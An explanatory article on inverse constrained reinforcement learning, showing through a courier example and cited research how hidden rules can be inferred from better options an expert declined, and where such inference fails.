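# Inferring unstated rules from the better options an expert did not take

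## What is inferred, and from what

Constraint inference means working out the unstated rules someone follows by watching what they do. The most useful evidence comes when a competent person passes up an option that would have served their apparent goal better, which gives the observer some reason to think a rule forbade it. People reason this way every day, and roboticists and machine-learning researchers have turned the reasoning into algorithms, mostly since the late 2010s.

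Suppose a courier must deliver a parcel across town and can take any of four routes. The observer has scored each route by how well it serves the delivery, with higher scores being better.

| Route | Goes through | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | the park | 3 |
| B | the park and a tunnel | 2 |
| C | the main road | 1 |
| D | the tunnel | 0 |

The courier takes C.

Routes A and B both score higher than C, the route the courier took. If the courier knows the town and wants what the scores measure, passing over A and B is odd, and a ban on riding through the park would explain both refusals. The observer learns nothing from the courier's refusal of D, because D scores lower than C and a courier under no rules would have refused it too. The tunnel that D runs through may or may not be off limits. B also runs through the tunnel, but a park ban already explains why the courier refused B, so that refusal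 isn't further evidence of a tunnel ban.

An observer could easily make the mistake of treating every route the courier didn't take as forbidden. That would rule out the tunnel as well as the park, leaving no route on the day roadworks close the main road, even though the tunnel might have been acceptable.

The research literature calls the courier the *expert*, the person or system whose choices the observer watches and who presumably knows the rules. The trip along C is a *demonstration*, a recorded choice or sequence of actions. The score is the *known reward*, the measure of success that the observer believes the expert was pursuing. Engineers often flip the sign and call it cost, so a lower-cost option in one paper is a higher-reward option in another. A and B are *forgone better options* because each appears open to the expert and scores higher than what the expert did. The option must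 appear open because avoiding a park path under a metre of floodwater is no evidence of a rule.

A ban on the park would be a *constraint*, a rule or limit that removes options whatever their reward. It is a hidden constraint if nobody told the observer about it. A *penalty* is an amount subtracted from the reward, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. Suppose there is no ban, but the courier dislikes the park enough to subtract 2.5 points from any route through it. Then A is worth 0.5 and B is worth −0.5, so C wins with 1 and the observer sees the same trip. The two couriers choose differently only when the rewards change. If an urgent parcel raises A's score to 6, the courier who dislikes the park rides through it, while the courier under the ban still takes the main road.

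The strength of the inference depends on what the observer can justifiably assume. Under strict enough assumptions, the observer can prove from A and B that there is a hidden rule. With a real courier, the rule is a reasonable guess, because the courier may have forgotten that the park path exists.

### Choices that unfold over time

The courier made one choice among four, but most experts in the research make hundreds of small choices in a row. The standard way to describe such a sequence is a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states (for the courier, the junctions of the town), a set of actions (the streets leading off each junction), a transition rule that gives the chance of each next state after each action, and a reward for every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the courier got there. A full description also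 fixes where the process starts, how long it can run and, usually, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to rewards the later they arrive.

A *trajectory* is the alternating sequence of states and actions in one complete run through such a process. Each of the four routes is a trajectory, and so is a demonstration that records every step. A *policy* generates trajectories by giving the probability of taking each action in every state. The observer sees only this trip, but the courier's policy also covers junctions that the trip never reached.

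Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write constraints into this picture by attaching a second number to each step, a cost c, and capping its total at some limit ε. The expert's problem is then to find the policy that will

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, Σ sums over all the steps, and E averages over all chance outcomes. The cost measures how far a step breaks the rule. The field also uses "cost" to mean reward with its sign reversed, but that is a different quantity. For the courier, let every step inside the park have a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0. Setting ε to zero closes the park altogether, which makes a hard constraint. Setting ε slightly above zero gives a *soft constraint*, a limit on how much or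 how often something may happen on average. The courier may then cut through the park occasionally, as long as the average cost stays under the cap.

Ordinary planning takes r, c and ε and finds the best policy. Constraint inference is the inverse problem, in which the observer has the reward r and some trajectories and tries to infer c.

### Why learn rules from behaviour at all

Someone who asks a friend to make toast doesn't usually add that the friend shouldn't break the plates. The friend already understands this rule and knows that it also applies to washing up. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar kitchen example to explain its goal. A household robot has neither the rule nor the understanding that it applies across tasks. Its owner could specify a torque limit for each joint, but "don't break things" is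 much harder to state mathematically. The owner may also never think to mention it, because human helpers never needed to be told.

Listing every rule by hand quickly becomes difficult. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander, uses driving as an example. A programmer would have to write down everything a driver attends to, including red lights, sidewalks and pedestrians, and then decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Some rules also change with circumstances. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a highway, where the gap between cars can safely shrink in slow, dense traffic but has to grow when the weather is bad and the cars are fast. Experienced drivers adjust for this all the time, but few could write down the formula.

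A rule learned in one task also has the advantage of carrying over to others. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, give the example of a self-driving car, which has to keep clear of the scene of an accident wherever it is going and however much of a hurry its passenger is in. They also think a constraint is the right form for such a rule, because a car has to avoid collisions outright and a penalty, however large, does not forbid them.

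Liu and colleagues describe a driving test bed, made from recorded traffic on German highways, in which a program has to recover a speed limit of 40 metres per second and a minimum gap of 20 metres to other cars. In robotics, the same methods could be used to infer the distances a robot should keep from people and objects, which task descriptions tend to leave out. Liu and colleagues concede that most testing has taken place in simulators, and that researchers have hardly studied how well the learned rules work on real machines.

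### Where the idea came from

Early work by control engineers inferred the objective rather than the constraints. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, took an optimal policy and its constraints as given and asked what criterion the policy was optimising. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory: given a control law (a policy for a machine), find all the performance indices (quantities to be minimised) for which that law is optimal. He solved it completely for linear systems with a single control variable and a quadratic cost. A stable control law in that class is optimal for some cost exactly when its return difference, a standard measure of how feedback acts in the loop, has a size of at least one at every frequency.

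Kalman asked for *all* the indices because one control law can be optimal for many. The same problem arose when Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the question to Markov decision processes. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the inference of the reward an expert pursues from the expert's behaviour. Many rewards fit any given behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward that most sharply separates what the expert did from the alternatives. Their method already used the options the expert did not take as evidence, though as evidence about goals.

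Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then presented an algorithm that finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even if it never identifies that reward. This is enough for copying the expert at the same job, but it is less useful for extracting one rule from the behaviour and applying it to a different job.

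Chou and colleagues swapped the known and the unknown. The observer knows the cost the expert was minimising, how the system moves, the limits on its controls, and where the trip starts and ends, and must infer a constraint. Their central observation generalises the courier's case. If a demonstration is safe and optimal, then every trajectory that has a lower cost and respects all the known limits must break the unknown constraint.

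The method has two stages. A sampling procedure first collects examples by a random walk through the set of trajectories that obey the known limits and score better than the demonstration. The program then divides the space into a grid and searches for a way to label the cells safe or unsafe so that every cell on a demonstration is safe and every better-scoring trajectory crosses at least one unsafe cell.

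A small test by Chou and colleagues illustrates how much an observer can learn from the shorter paths an expert rejected. They hid a U-shaped forbidden region in a five-by-five grid, which allows 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) possible forbidden regions, and supplied four demonstrations of shortest paths around the U. An observer who used only the fact that the cells the expert crossed were safe would still face 256 possible regions after all four demonstrations. Also using the shorter paths the expert had rejected cut the number to 3. After a single demonstration, the two figures were 262,144 and 11,648. More demonstrations could not have narrowed down the last three candidates, because no task on that grid offers a shorter path through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

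Researchers now mostly call this line of work *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. It infers the constraints an expert obeys from the expert's behaviour, usually with the reward taken as known. Many methods run in a loop. A planner with no constraints proposes the best trajectory. If the expert did something else, the program marks some part of the proposal as off limits, and the planner tries again until its proposals match the demonstrations. In the courier's town, the first proposal is A. If the program marks the park as off limits, the second proposal is C, which matches the demonstration, so the loop stops without considering the tunnel.

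Researchers disagree somewhat about what the loop should produce. Chou and colleagues want the constraint itself. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery the wrong goal on realistic problems, because it takes strong assumptions and because two constraints that differ only in places the expert never goes will look identical. They instead seek a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert while violating the true constraint hardly more than the expert does, and they prove that enough rounds of their procedure will produce one. That seems like the right goal for a robot that stays in one kitchen doing the jobs it has watched, but anyone who wants to read the rule or transfer it to another machine still needs to recover the constraint itself.

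*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) applies the 2018 idea to simulated robots whose physics the observer does not know beforehand. The program first uses the expert's recorded movements to learn a model of how the robot responds to its controls. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, randomly perturbs the controls, and simulates the results with the model. It keeps the variants that would have received more reward than the expert's own actions. The comparison includes an estimate of the reward the robot could still receive afterwards, so a variant does not count as better if its early gain leaves the robot in a bad position. The variants it keeps serve as the better options the expert did not take. A neural network learns to classify them as forbidden and the expert's own movements as permitted,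 so the rule can be inferred without any robot breaking it.

On five simulated control tasks, the resulting policies spent 35 to 97 per cent less time in violation than those from ICSDICE, an earlier method that also works from fixed recordings. The new method learned the constraint from 50,000 expert steps, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps of inferior and possibly rule-breaking behaviour. Reward and safety both improved on two of the tasks, but there was a trade-off between them on the other three. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the manufactured options are only as good as the learned model is away from the demonstrations, and that the main version of the method still assumes the observer knows the reward.

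*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) challenges that second assumption. It criticizes existing methods for taking the reward as fully known and treating all the demonstrations as coming from one type of expert. Its own method groups the demonstrations, learns separate reward weights for each group, and looks for constraints that all the groups share. If some couriers at a firm hate hills and others don't mind them, the observer would look for streets that none of them ever use, even when their own preferences would send them there.

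## When a forgone better option proves that a rule exists

If the courier always takes the best route the rules allow, and route A respects every rule the observer already knew, then the courier's refusal of A proves that a hidden rule exists. Otherwise the courier would have taken A or something at least as good.

Chou and colleagues applied this argument to whole trips. Zhang and colleagues later proved a version (their Lemma 1) that also works for a short stretch of a longer trip. This helps in practice because an observer can rarely simulate hundreds of alternative steps accurately.

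### The lemma and its proof

The expert's recorded trajectory runs from time 0 to time T. The observer picks a window of H steps, starting at time i, and imagines a different sequence of actions from the state the expert was in at that moment. Each action leads to a definite next state, with no element of chance. The imagined states and actions are xₕ and uₕ, with h counting from 0 to H − 1, and z is the state at the end of the window. The total value of the alternative is

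J = Σ γʰ r(xₕ, uₕ) + γᴴ V*(z)

The sum is the reward collected inside the window. V*(z) is the most reward anyone could still collect from z in the time that remains without breaking a rule. If every way of continuing from z breaks a rule, V*(z) is minus infinity. A step breaks the hidden constraint when c(xₕ, uₕ) > 0. Lemma 1 then reads: if the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one,

J(alternative) > J(expert)  ⟹  c(xₕ, uₕ) > 0 for at least one step h in the window

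The proof is by contradiction. The expert's whole trajectory is the best permitted one, so the part from time i onwards must be the best permitted way to continue from there. Otherwise the expert could have swapped in a better ending. J(expert) is therefore the reward R that the expert collected from time i to the end.

Suppose an alternative breaks no rule inside the window. If there is no permitted way to continue from its end state z, then V*(z) is minus infinity, so J is too, and J can't exceed R. If there is a permitted way to continue, joining the best one to the end of the alternative gives a complete path that is permitted at every step and has value J. R is the highest value of any permitted path from that starting state, so J is at most R. Therefore, any alternative with J > R must break a rule somewhere in the window.

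The lemma doesn't show which step broke the rule. It also applies only if the alternative is strictly better, because an expert with two equally good permitted options can take only one.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) proves a related result for soft constraints, which cap the expert's average cost. If an untaken action would have earned more than the expert's own, the expert's average cost must already be at the cap. If a courier may use the park on one trip in ten, and refuses it today although it is quicker, the courier has either used up the allowance or isn't choosing optimally. With any allowance left, using the park slightly more often would have been permitted and better.

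### What has to be true

The deduction rests on five premises.

- The known reward is what the expert was actually pursuing. A courier paid by the hour may have no interest in the quickest route.
- The alternative was really open to the expert. It has to obey the actual physics and every limit the observer already knows about.
- The comparison counts what happens afterwards, which is the job of V*(z).
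- The expert knew that the alternative existed.
- The expert chose the best permitted option, and didn't settle for one that was good enough.

Zhang and colleagues combine the last two into a single strong assumption, that the expert's trajectory is globally optimal. Yet they describe the demonstrations their method learns from as only *locally* optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would improve them. A courier could meet that standard while overlooking a better route on the other side of town. They also call the assumptions sufficient conditions and don't expect them to hold exactly in practice. If one fails, the hidden rule may still exist, but the forgone better option no longer proves it.

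An observer can be wrong about the reward, the expert's knowledge or the expert's competence, and each is a large subject of its own. Judging whether the better option was available, and what its later consequences would have been, depends on the observer's own work. Even with a perfect expert, an observer who misjudges which options were available, or who counts consequences over too short a period, will infer rules that don't exist.

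### Options that exist only in the observer's model

Chou and colleagues could rule out impossible paths because they assumed the observer knows how the system moves. An observer who has to learn this from data can easily mistake an impossible path for one the expert could have taken.

Suppose the observer's map shows a footpath as 200 metres long when it is really two kilometres. The footpath looks like by far the best route, so when the courier never uses it, the observer concludes that a rule forbids it. If the main road later closes, the observer will refuse to take the footpath, even though it is only slow and not forbidden.

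Robotics researchers know this problem well from *world models*, learned simulators that predict what will follow from an action. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a world model generating video of a robot arm successfully grasping an object when the same actions fail on the real robot. The model predicts each new stretch of video partly from its own earlier predictions, so small errors grow. Its predictions also get worse as the robot's behaviour moves away from the behaviour in the training data. A program optimised against the model learns to exploit these errors. *Deep SPI* (2025) gives a toy example in which a model assigns a reward of 20 to a state whose true reward is negative. The policy that gathered the data almost never took the action leading to that state, so the model had little data to correct the error.

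Constraint inference is very vulnerable to model error, because the observer learns the model from an expert who stays out of forbidden places and then uses it to predict what would have happened in places the expert never went. The observer also keeps only the alternatives that look better than what the expert did, which favours alternatives that the model overrates. Suppose the observer tries 64 variations on one stretch of a demonstration, the number Zhang and colleagues use, and all 64 are permitted and slightly worse than the expert's choice. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of overrating each one enough to make it look better, and the errors are independent, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one will look like a forgone better option.

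A robot training itself could discover such errors by trying the actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that model errors are more dangerous when an observer has only fixed recordings, because the observer can't test the actions this way. Trying the option might also break the rule the observer is looking for.

Yue and colleagues work out how far errors in the model can carry over into the inferred rule. For a hard constraint, their bound reduces to

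|c − ĉ| ≤ |A − Â| ζ

Here c is the true cost of an action and ĉ is a cost that fits the observer's estimates. A is the action's *advantage*, meaning how much more reward it brings than the expert's own behaviour from the same state, and Â is the observer's estimate of it. The factor ζ converts reward into cost. The bound on |A − Â| multiplies errors about where actions lead by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 198 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, because a wrong prediction at one step affects the value of everything that follows. The limit on ζ also grows as the smallest nonzero advantage shrinks, so the guarantee is weakest when some options bring only slightly more or less reward than the expert's choice. These are worst cases, and typical errors could be far smaller.

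The only direct check on learned models is encouraging. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, 92 to 100 per cent of the alternatives that looked better under the learned model broke the hidden rule at some point, depending on the task. But the test was fairly easy to pass. On one of the five tasks, the rule is so strict that about 74 per cent of the steps in the benchmark's lower-quality data also break it, so an alternative chosen for no good reason would often have broken it too.

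### Comparisons that stop too early

An observer with a perfect map can still go wrong by comparing only part of each trip. Suppose the courier comes to a junction and stays on the high street instead of taking an alley. The observer times the next three streets on each route.

| | Next three streets | Rest of the trip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High street (taken) | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 22 minutes |
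| Alley (not taken) | 7 minutes | 17 minutes | 24 minutes |

The alley saves 3 minutes over the three streets, but it comes out on the wrong side of the railway, which adds 5 minutes later on. The courier therefore had a reason to avoid it even without a rule. An observer who counts only the three streets will miss this and infer that a rule forbids the alley.

Adding the value of the end state corrects the comparison. If the reward is minus the number of minutes, with no discounting, the high street is worth −10 + (−12) = −22 and the alley −7 + (−17) = −24. The alley is no longer a forgone better option, so the observer infers nothing from it. An observer who leaves out the end state will also miss real evidence of a rule when the expert forgoes a detour that adds 5 minutes now but saves 8 later, because the detour looks worse in a short window.

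V* has to be the value of the best *permitted* continuation, which is a problem because the observer doesn't yet know what the rules permit. Suppose that from the end of the alley the courier could reach the customer in 11 minutes by cutting through the forbidden park. An observer who ignores the unknown rule will value the alley at −7 + (−11) = −18, better than the high street, and will mark the alley as off limits. A hidden rule does exist, and the complete path through the alley and the park breaks it, but the violation happens in the park, after the window, and the alley itself is permitted.

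Zhang and colleagues get round this by estimating V* from the expert's records. For each state the expert visited, they add up the reward the expert went on to collect and train a network to predict that total. Since the expert obeyed the rules, these totals come only from permitted continuations. The estimate may be poor at the end of the alley, because the courier never stood there and the network has to extrapolate from places that may not be much like it.

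Longer windows depend less on that guess but give the model's errors more time to build up. Zhang and colleagues tried windows of 12, 24 and 48 steps, and the 24-step windows led to the fewest violations on all five of their simulated tasks.

Chou and colleagues avoid the end-state problem by comparing complete trips, or by changing only a segment that leaves the demonstration and later rejoins it. If the alley had brought the courier back to the high street at the same junction, the rest of the trip would have been the same on both routes, and the alley would have made the whole trip 3 minutes shorter. This works when improving the first part of a trip always improves the whole trip, as it does whenever each step is scored separately and the scores are added. It can fail with other goals. If the customer wants the parcel at exactly noon, a quicker segment that brings the courier to the door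 at 11.50 makes the trip worse.

### Which refusals count as evidence

Most options an expert passes over are worse than the one chosen, like the courier's route D, and the lemma does not apply to them.

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) simulated an agent crossing a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The agent moved one cell at a time in any direction, including diagonally, and earned more reward for shorter paths. The hidden rules included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. From 100 demonstrations, the program recovered other constraints correctly but never found that one. An agent heading to the bottom right has almost no use for a move up and to the left, so we wouldn't expect to see that move in the demonstrations even without the ban.

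Missing the rule does no harm as long as the task stays the same. But a robot that applied the learned rules to a new task, going from the bottom-right corner to the top-left, would make the banned move immediately, because that move would now be the quickest.

Some experts' choices reveal little for the same reason. Chou and colleagues point out that when an expert is minimising distance and travels in a straight line, there is no shorter path the expert could have rejected. The observer learns that the line is safe but nothing about the ground on either side.

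Yue and colleagues build the distinction into their definition of a cost that fits the expert's behaviour. An untaken action with a positive advantage must have a higher cost than the expert's action. An untaken action with a zero or negative advantage is "non-critical", and they give it no extra cost because they want the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. This preference for the simplest explanation is not evidence that the action is allowed. The up-left diagonal, for example, would be non-critical even though it was banned.

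It is less clear what a forgone option proves when it is only as good as the expert's choice. When Yue and colleagues informally introduce their definition, they say that a path must break a constraint if it earns as much as the expert's but doesn't overlap with it. Under their formal definition, however, an equally good action is non-critical. The formal version seems right for an expert who simply picks a best option, since that expert may choose between equal routes by habit. The informal claim holds only if the expert would eventually use every equally good permitted route.

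An expert's failure to take worse options can also be informative if the expert is known to be a little erratic. Liu and colleagues describe a common assumption that experts take every permitted action, including poor ones, with some probability above zero. Under that assumption, the long absence of an action suggests that it is forbidden. If a courier who was allowed to use the tunnel would take it on 2 per cent of trips, there is a 13 per cent chance of seeing no tunnel trips in 100, and about a 0.2 per cent chance in 300. This evidence is statistical and never amounts to proof, and it depends on knowing how often the expert does something pointless. For a move as useless as the up-left diagonal, the number of demonstrations required could be enormous.

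### A ban or a physical limit

Even when every premise holds, the observer learns only that something kept the expert from the better option. Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviour that is "infeasible or prohibited", and illustrate both with a car. A general-purpose model of driving might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 metres per second squared. A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because that is the speed limit, and never accelerates at more than 4 metres per second squared, because its engine isn't powerful enough. Both limits appear the same way in the recordings, as combinations of states and actions that never occur.

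The difference matters when the road or the car changes. On a road with a higher limit, the same car may legally go faster but can't accelerate any harder, while a more powerful car on the original road can accelerate harder but is still bound by the same speed limit. An observer who has watched only one car on one road can't predict either result. Watching several cars on several roads would help, because the legal limit should depend on the road and the mechanical limit on the car.

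The two kinds of limit can also merge into a single inferred rule. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a forest driver whose only rule is not to hit a tree. A good driver also avoids positions from which the car can't stop or turn in time. A *backward reachable tube* is the set of all states in which a collision has happened or has become unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues prove that forbidding the whole tube leaves the driver with the same best policies as forbidding only the collisions, so we can't tell from safe driving alone which rule the driver had in mind. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, a standard method of constraint inference recovers the tube.

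The size of the tube, or forbidden zone, depends on the vehicle. Qadri and colleagues simulated car-like robots steering around a circular obstacle, using about 200 pairs of starting points and goals. The robot with weaker control over its speed and steering produced a larger zone around the same obstacle. If a more agile robot uses that zone, it will avoid ground it could cross safely. Transfer from a very agile robot to a clumsy one works better, because the agile robot's zone is hardly larger than the obstacle, and a planner for the clumsy robot can work out the extra margin it needs. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several kinds of vehicle and keeping only the area that all of them avoided, though they haven't tested this.

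*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that a robot can move unsafely if it uses a constraint in an environment that differs from the one where a program learned it.

The deduction also doesn't show that the rule is justified, since the proof uses only the fact that the expert obeyed it. The courier makes the same trip whether the park is closed to protect nesting birds or because a manager dislikes the people who live beyond it. The rule may even apply only to this courier, if the park keeper banned him after an accident. The observer can correctly conclude that something ruled out the park, but would have to ask someone whether other couriers should avoid it too.

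## Finding which part of the option was forbidden

A refused route shows that something along it was off limits, but not which part. Suppose the observer knows only that the courier took the main road and refused route B, which runs through the park and the tunnel. The park, the tunnel, or both may be closed. If the observer then learns that the courier also refused route A, which runs only through the park, any rule that explains that refusal must close the park.

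A rule could close any combination of the park, the tunnel and the main road, so there are eight possible rules, including the one that closes nothing.

| Evidence so far | Possible rules left | What they close |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Any combination |
| The courier took the main road | 4 | Nothing, the park, the tunnel, or both |
| The courier refused B | 3 | The park, the tunnel, or both |
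| The courier refused A | 2 | The park, or both |

Machine-learning researchers call the set of rules that still fit the evidence the *version space*. Here it never shrinks to a single rule, because the courier's actions don't show whether the tunnel is open.

### Turning refusals into conditions

Chou and colleagues do the same elimination by computer for spaces with far more than three places. The first stage of their 2018 method collects trajectories that are better than the expert's and obey the known limits. They consider this stage the hardest because finding a better way to do a task is itself a planning problem.

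Their sampling procedure, *hit-and-run*, treats each trajectory as a point in a space with many dimensions. It starts from one lower-cost trajectory, picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set of lower-cost and physically possible trajectories, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the samples spread evenly over the set.

The program then gives each cell z of its grid an unknown value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The evidence sets two kinds of condition:

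Σ O(z) = 0, summing over the cells on each demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1, summing over the cells on each cheaper trajectory

In the courier's town, these become O(main road) = 0, O(park) ≥ 1 and O(park) + O(tunnel) ≥ 1. A problem like this, where the unknowns must be whole numbers, is an *integer program*, and standard software can search for a solution.

A single solution could be misleading, because the software might return a rule that closes both the park and the tunnel when the evidence only requires closing the park. To find out which cells must be forbidden, the program takes each cell that no demonstration crossed, sets it to "permitted", and checks whether any solution remains. If the park is permitted, nothing explains the refusal of A, so the park must be forbidden in every solution. If the tunnel is permitted, the rule that closes only the park still works, so the tunnel's status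 remains uncertain. This takes one search per cell, and the searches can run at the same time. Listing every solution instead could take as long as trying every possible labelling of the grid.

All this assumes the demonstrations are optimal, though Chou and colleagues also give a correction for experts who fall short by a known margin.

### Changing one point at a time

An expert's refusal of a long path is weak evidence because any part of the path could be the reason for the refusal. Consider a grid of 25 cells, which has 2²⁵ possible rules, and a better path that crosses seven of them. If the first and last cells are permitted, the refusal shows only that at least one of the five cells in between is forbidden. This eliminates only the rules that permit all five, which are one in 32 of the possible rules.

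If the better path differs from the demonstration at only one cell, that cell must be forbidden, because the expert has already shown that the others are permitted. This eliminates half of all possible rules. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of a demonstration fixed and sample better replacements for short stretches of it, sometimes for a single point.

Changing only one point on a path isn't always physically possible. A car can't jump a metre to the left and then return to its original path at its original speed. To pass through a different point, it has to steer differently beforehand and correct afterwards, which changes several points at once. If only one sequence of controls leads from one end of a stretch to the other, there is no alternative to compare. In general, the fewer ways a machine can move, the harder it is to locate the rule it was following.

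### What is left in doubt on a small grid

The elimination can work quickly, as it did when Chou and colleagues hid a U-shaped forbidden region in a five-by-five grid. The expert could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells and took the shortest permitted path. The grid was small enough for the program to list every shorter path without sampling.

| Demonstrations | Rules left, using only the cells the expert crossed | Rules left, also using the cheaper paths not taken |
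|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The number in the middle column halves each time the expert enters a new cell. After four demonstrations it is 256, or 2⁸, so the expert has entered 17 of the 25 cells and not the other eight. An observer who uses only the cells the expert entered learns nothing about those eight.

The better paths show that six of the eight cells are forbidden, since all three remaining rules forbid them. At least one of the other two must also be forbidden, because otherwise the expert could have taken a better path. We can't yet tell whether it is the first, the second or both.

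Better paths can't separate the three rules, because none on this grid crosses just one of the two doubtful cells. Forbidding either cell alone would explain every refusal, and so would forbidding both. And if both are forbidden, the expert will never show that one of them is allowed by crossing it.

The doubt matters little to a robot that also seeks the shortest path between permitted cells, because it will find no forbidden shortcut under any of the three rules. It could matter to a robot with a different goal, such as staying close to a wall, because its best path might enter only one of the doubtful cells.

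### Why only the edge is certain

On larger maps, most of a forbidden region can remain in doubt. Chou and colleagues prove that if a system moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, the observer can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the region's edge, no matter how many demonstrations there are.

To prove that a particular point is forbidden, the observer must know that every other point on the better trajectory is permitted, including the points immediately before and after it. Since the system reached this point from a permitted one in a single step, the point can be at most one step inside the forbidden region.

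Suppose the courier's closed park is 300 metres wide and the observer records positions every 50 metres. A shortcut across the middle has several recorded positions inside the park. A rule closing only the outer 50 metres would explain why the courier refused the shortcut, just as the park ban alone explained the refusal of B, regardless of the tunnel. The observer therefore can't prove that the centre is closed. If the observer records positions more often, the band the observer can prove is closed gets thinner, and for a continuous path it shrinks to the park's edge.

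This hardly affects a vehicle that has to cross the edge to reach the middle, but it would affect a drone that could land in the middle of the park from above, since the courier's refusals don't prove that landing there is forbidden.

Even the outer band may have gaps. In tests with a larger U-shaped region, the program couldn't prove that cells along the region's long straight edges were forbidden, because no shorter path from any start to any goal entered that part of the region at only one point.

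The program can also mark the wrong place as forbidden when it checks a continuous path only at intervals. In a test with a simulated car, it marked a cluster of permitted cells near the true region. Some of the better trajectories took a detour through cells that no demonstration had crossed, and made up the extra distance by cutting through the forbidden region. If none of the recorded points on such a trajectory fall inside that region, the program can only explain the violation by marking cells on the detour. Chou and colleagues prove a limit on how far outside the true region these errors can extend, and the program corrects them if a later demonstration crosses the cells.

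### Assuming a shape

An observer who knows something about the shape of the forbidden region can infer more about its interior. If the city only closes whole parks, proving that one edge of a park is closed proves that all of it is. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, assume that the forbidden region is made of simple shapes such as boxes. The program searches for the positions of the boxes' sides instead of labelling cells. It can then classify any point as certainly permitted, certainly forbidden or still in doubt.

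Representing the rule as a shape also keeps the problem manageable as dimensions are added. A rule about how a robot arm holds a cup of coffee might limit three coordinates of position and three angles. Dividing each of the six into ten gives a grid of a million cells, but a six-dimensional box can be described with twelve numbers. Chou and colleagues recovered such a rule almost exactly from seven optimal demonstrations by a simulated arm. They also recovered a quadcopter's limits on rotation speed from two demonstrations.

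Whether the program's certainty is justified depends on the shape it assumes for the forbidden region. A U-shaped region takes three boxes to describe. Two boxes were enough to fit the first two demonstrations, but the program then marked some permitted ground as forbidden. A third demonstration forced it to use three boxes, and the error disappeared. Chou and colleagues prove that with too few boxes, even the points the program marks as certain may be wrong. With more boxes than necessary, those points are correct, but the program may mark fewer of them. The demonstrations can't show how many boxes are enough, because part of the rule may not have affected any of them.

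Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, use distance to avoid assuming a shape for the forbidden region. They treat every point on a demonstration as permitted and every point on a higher-reward path as unlabelled. The program marks an unlabelled point as forbidden if it is far enough from the nearest demonstrated points, then trains a classifier on the permitted and forbidden points. The classifier can learn curved boundaries, such as the edge of the space a robot should leave around a set of cups. But distance from past behaviour is only evidence that a point is forbidden, not proof. The user also has to choose the distance threshold, which Peng and Billard admit can be tricky. At a threshold of zero, the program would forbid almost everything on the higher-reward paths that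 the expert hadn't visited.

### Finding the edge from how the expert behaves near it

An expert's path can also reveal where a limit lies. Suppose a driver wants to go as fast as possible but holds exactly 100 km/h on an empty road. Going faster would bring more reward, so something must be stopping the driver at 100. But if the driver also cares about fuel, and 80 km/h is the best compromise, we don't need a rule to explain why the driver holds 80.

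The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, or KKT conditions, express this reasoning mathematically. They describe what must normally be true at the best point within a set of limits. With r as the reward and c as the constraint, where c ≤ 0 means permitted, and leaving out the terms for the physics, they are

∇r = λ∇c,  λ ≥ 0,  c ≤ 0,  λc = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction and steepness of the fastest increase. In the first equation, the constraint exactly offsets any gain in reward from a small change, and λ is the strength of that offset. The last equation makes λ zero unless c is zero, so a limit can only affect an expert who is exactly at it. In the driving example, λ is positive for the driver at 100 km/h and zero for the driver at 80.

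Zhang and colleagues combine these conditions with forgone better options in a method they call Counterfactual KKT. The program finds the better options by perturbing the expert's actions in its learned model and looking for higher-scoring variants. A neural network gives each state a separate score, with a positive score meaning that the state is forbidden. Training lowers this score for the expert's states, raises its average along each variant the program kept, and adjusts the network so that the demonstrations come closer to satisfying the KKT conditions.

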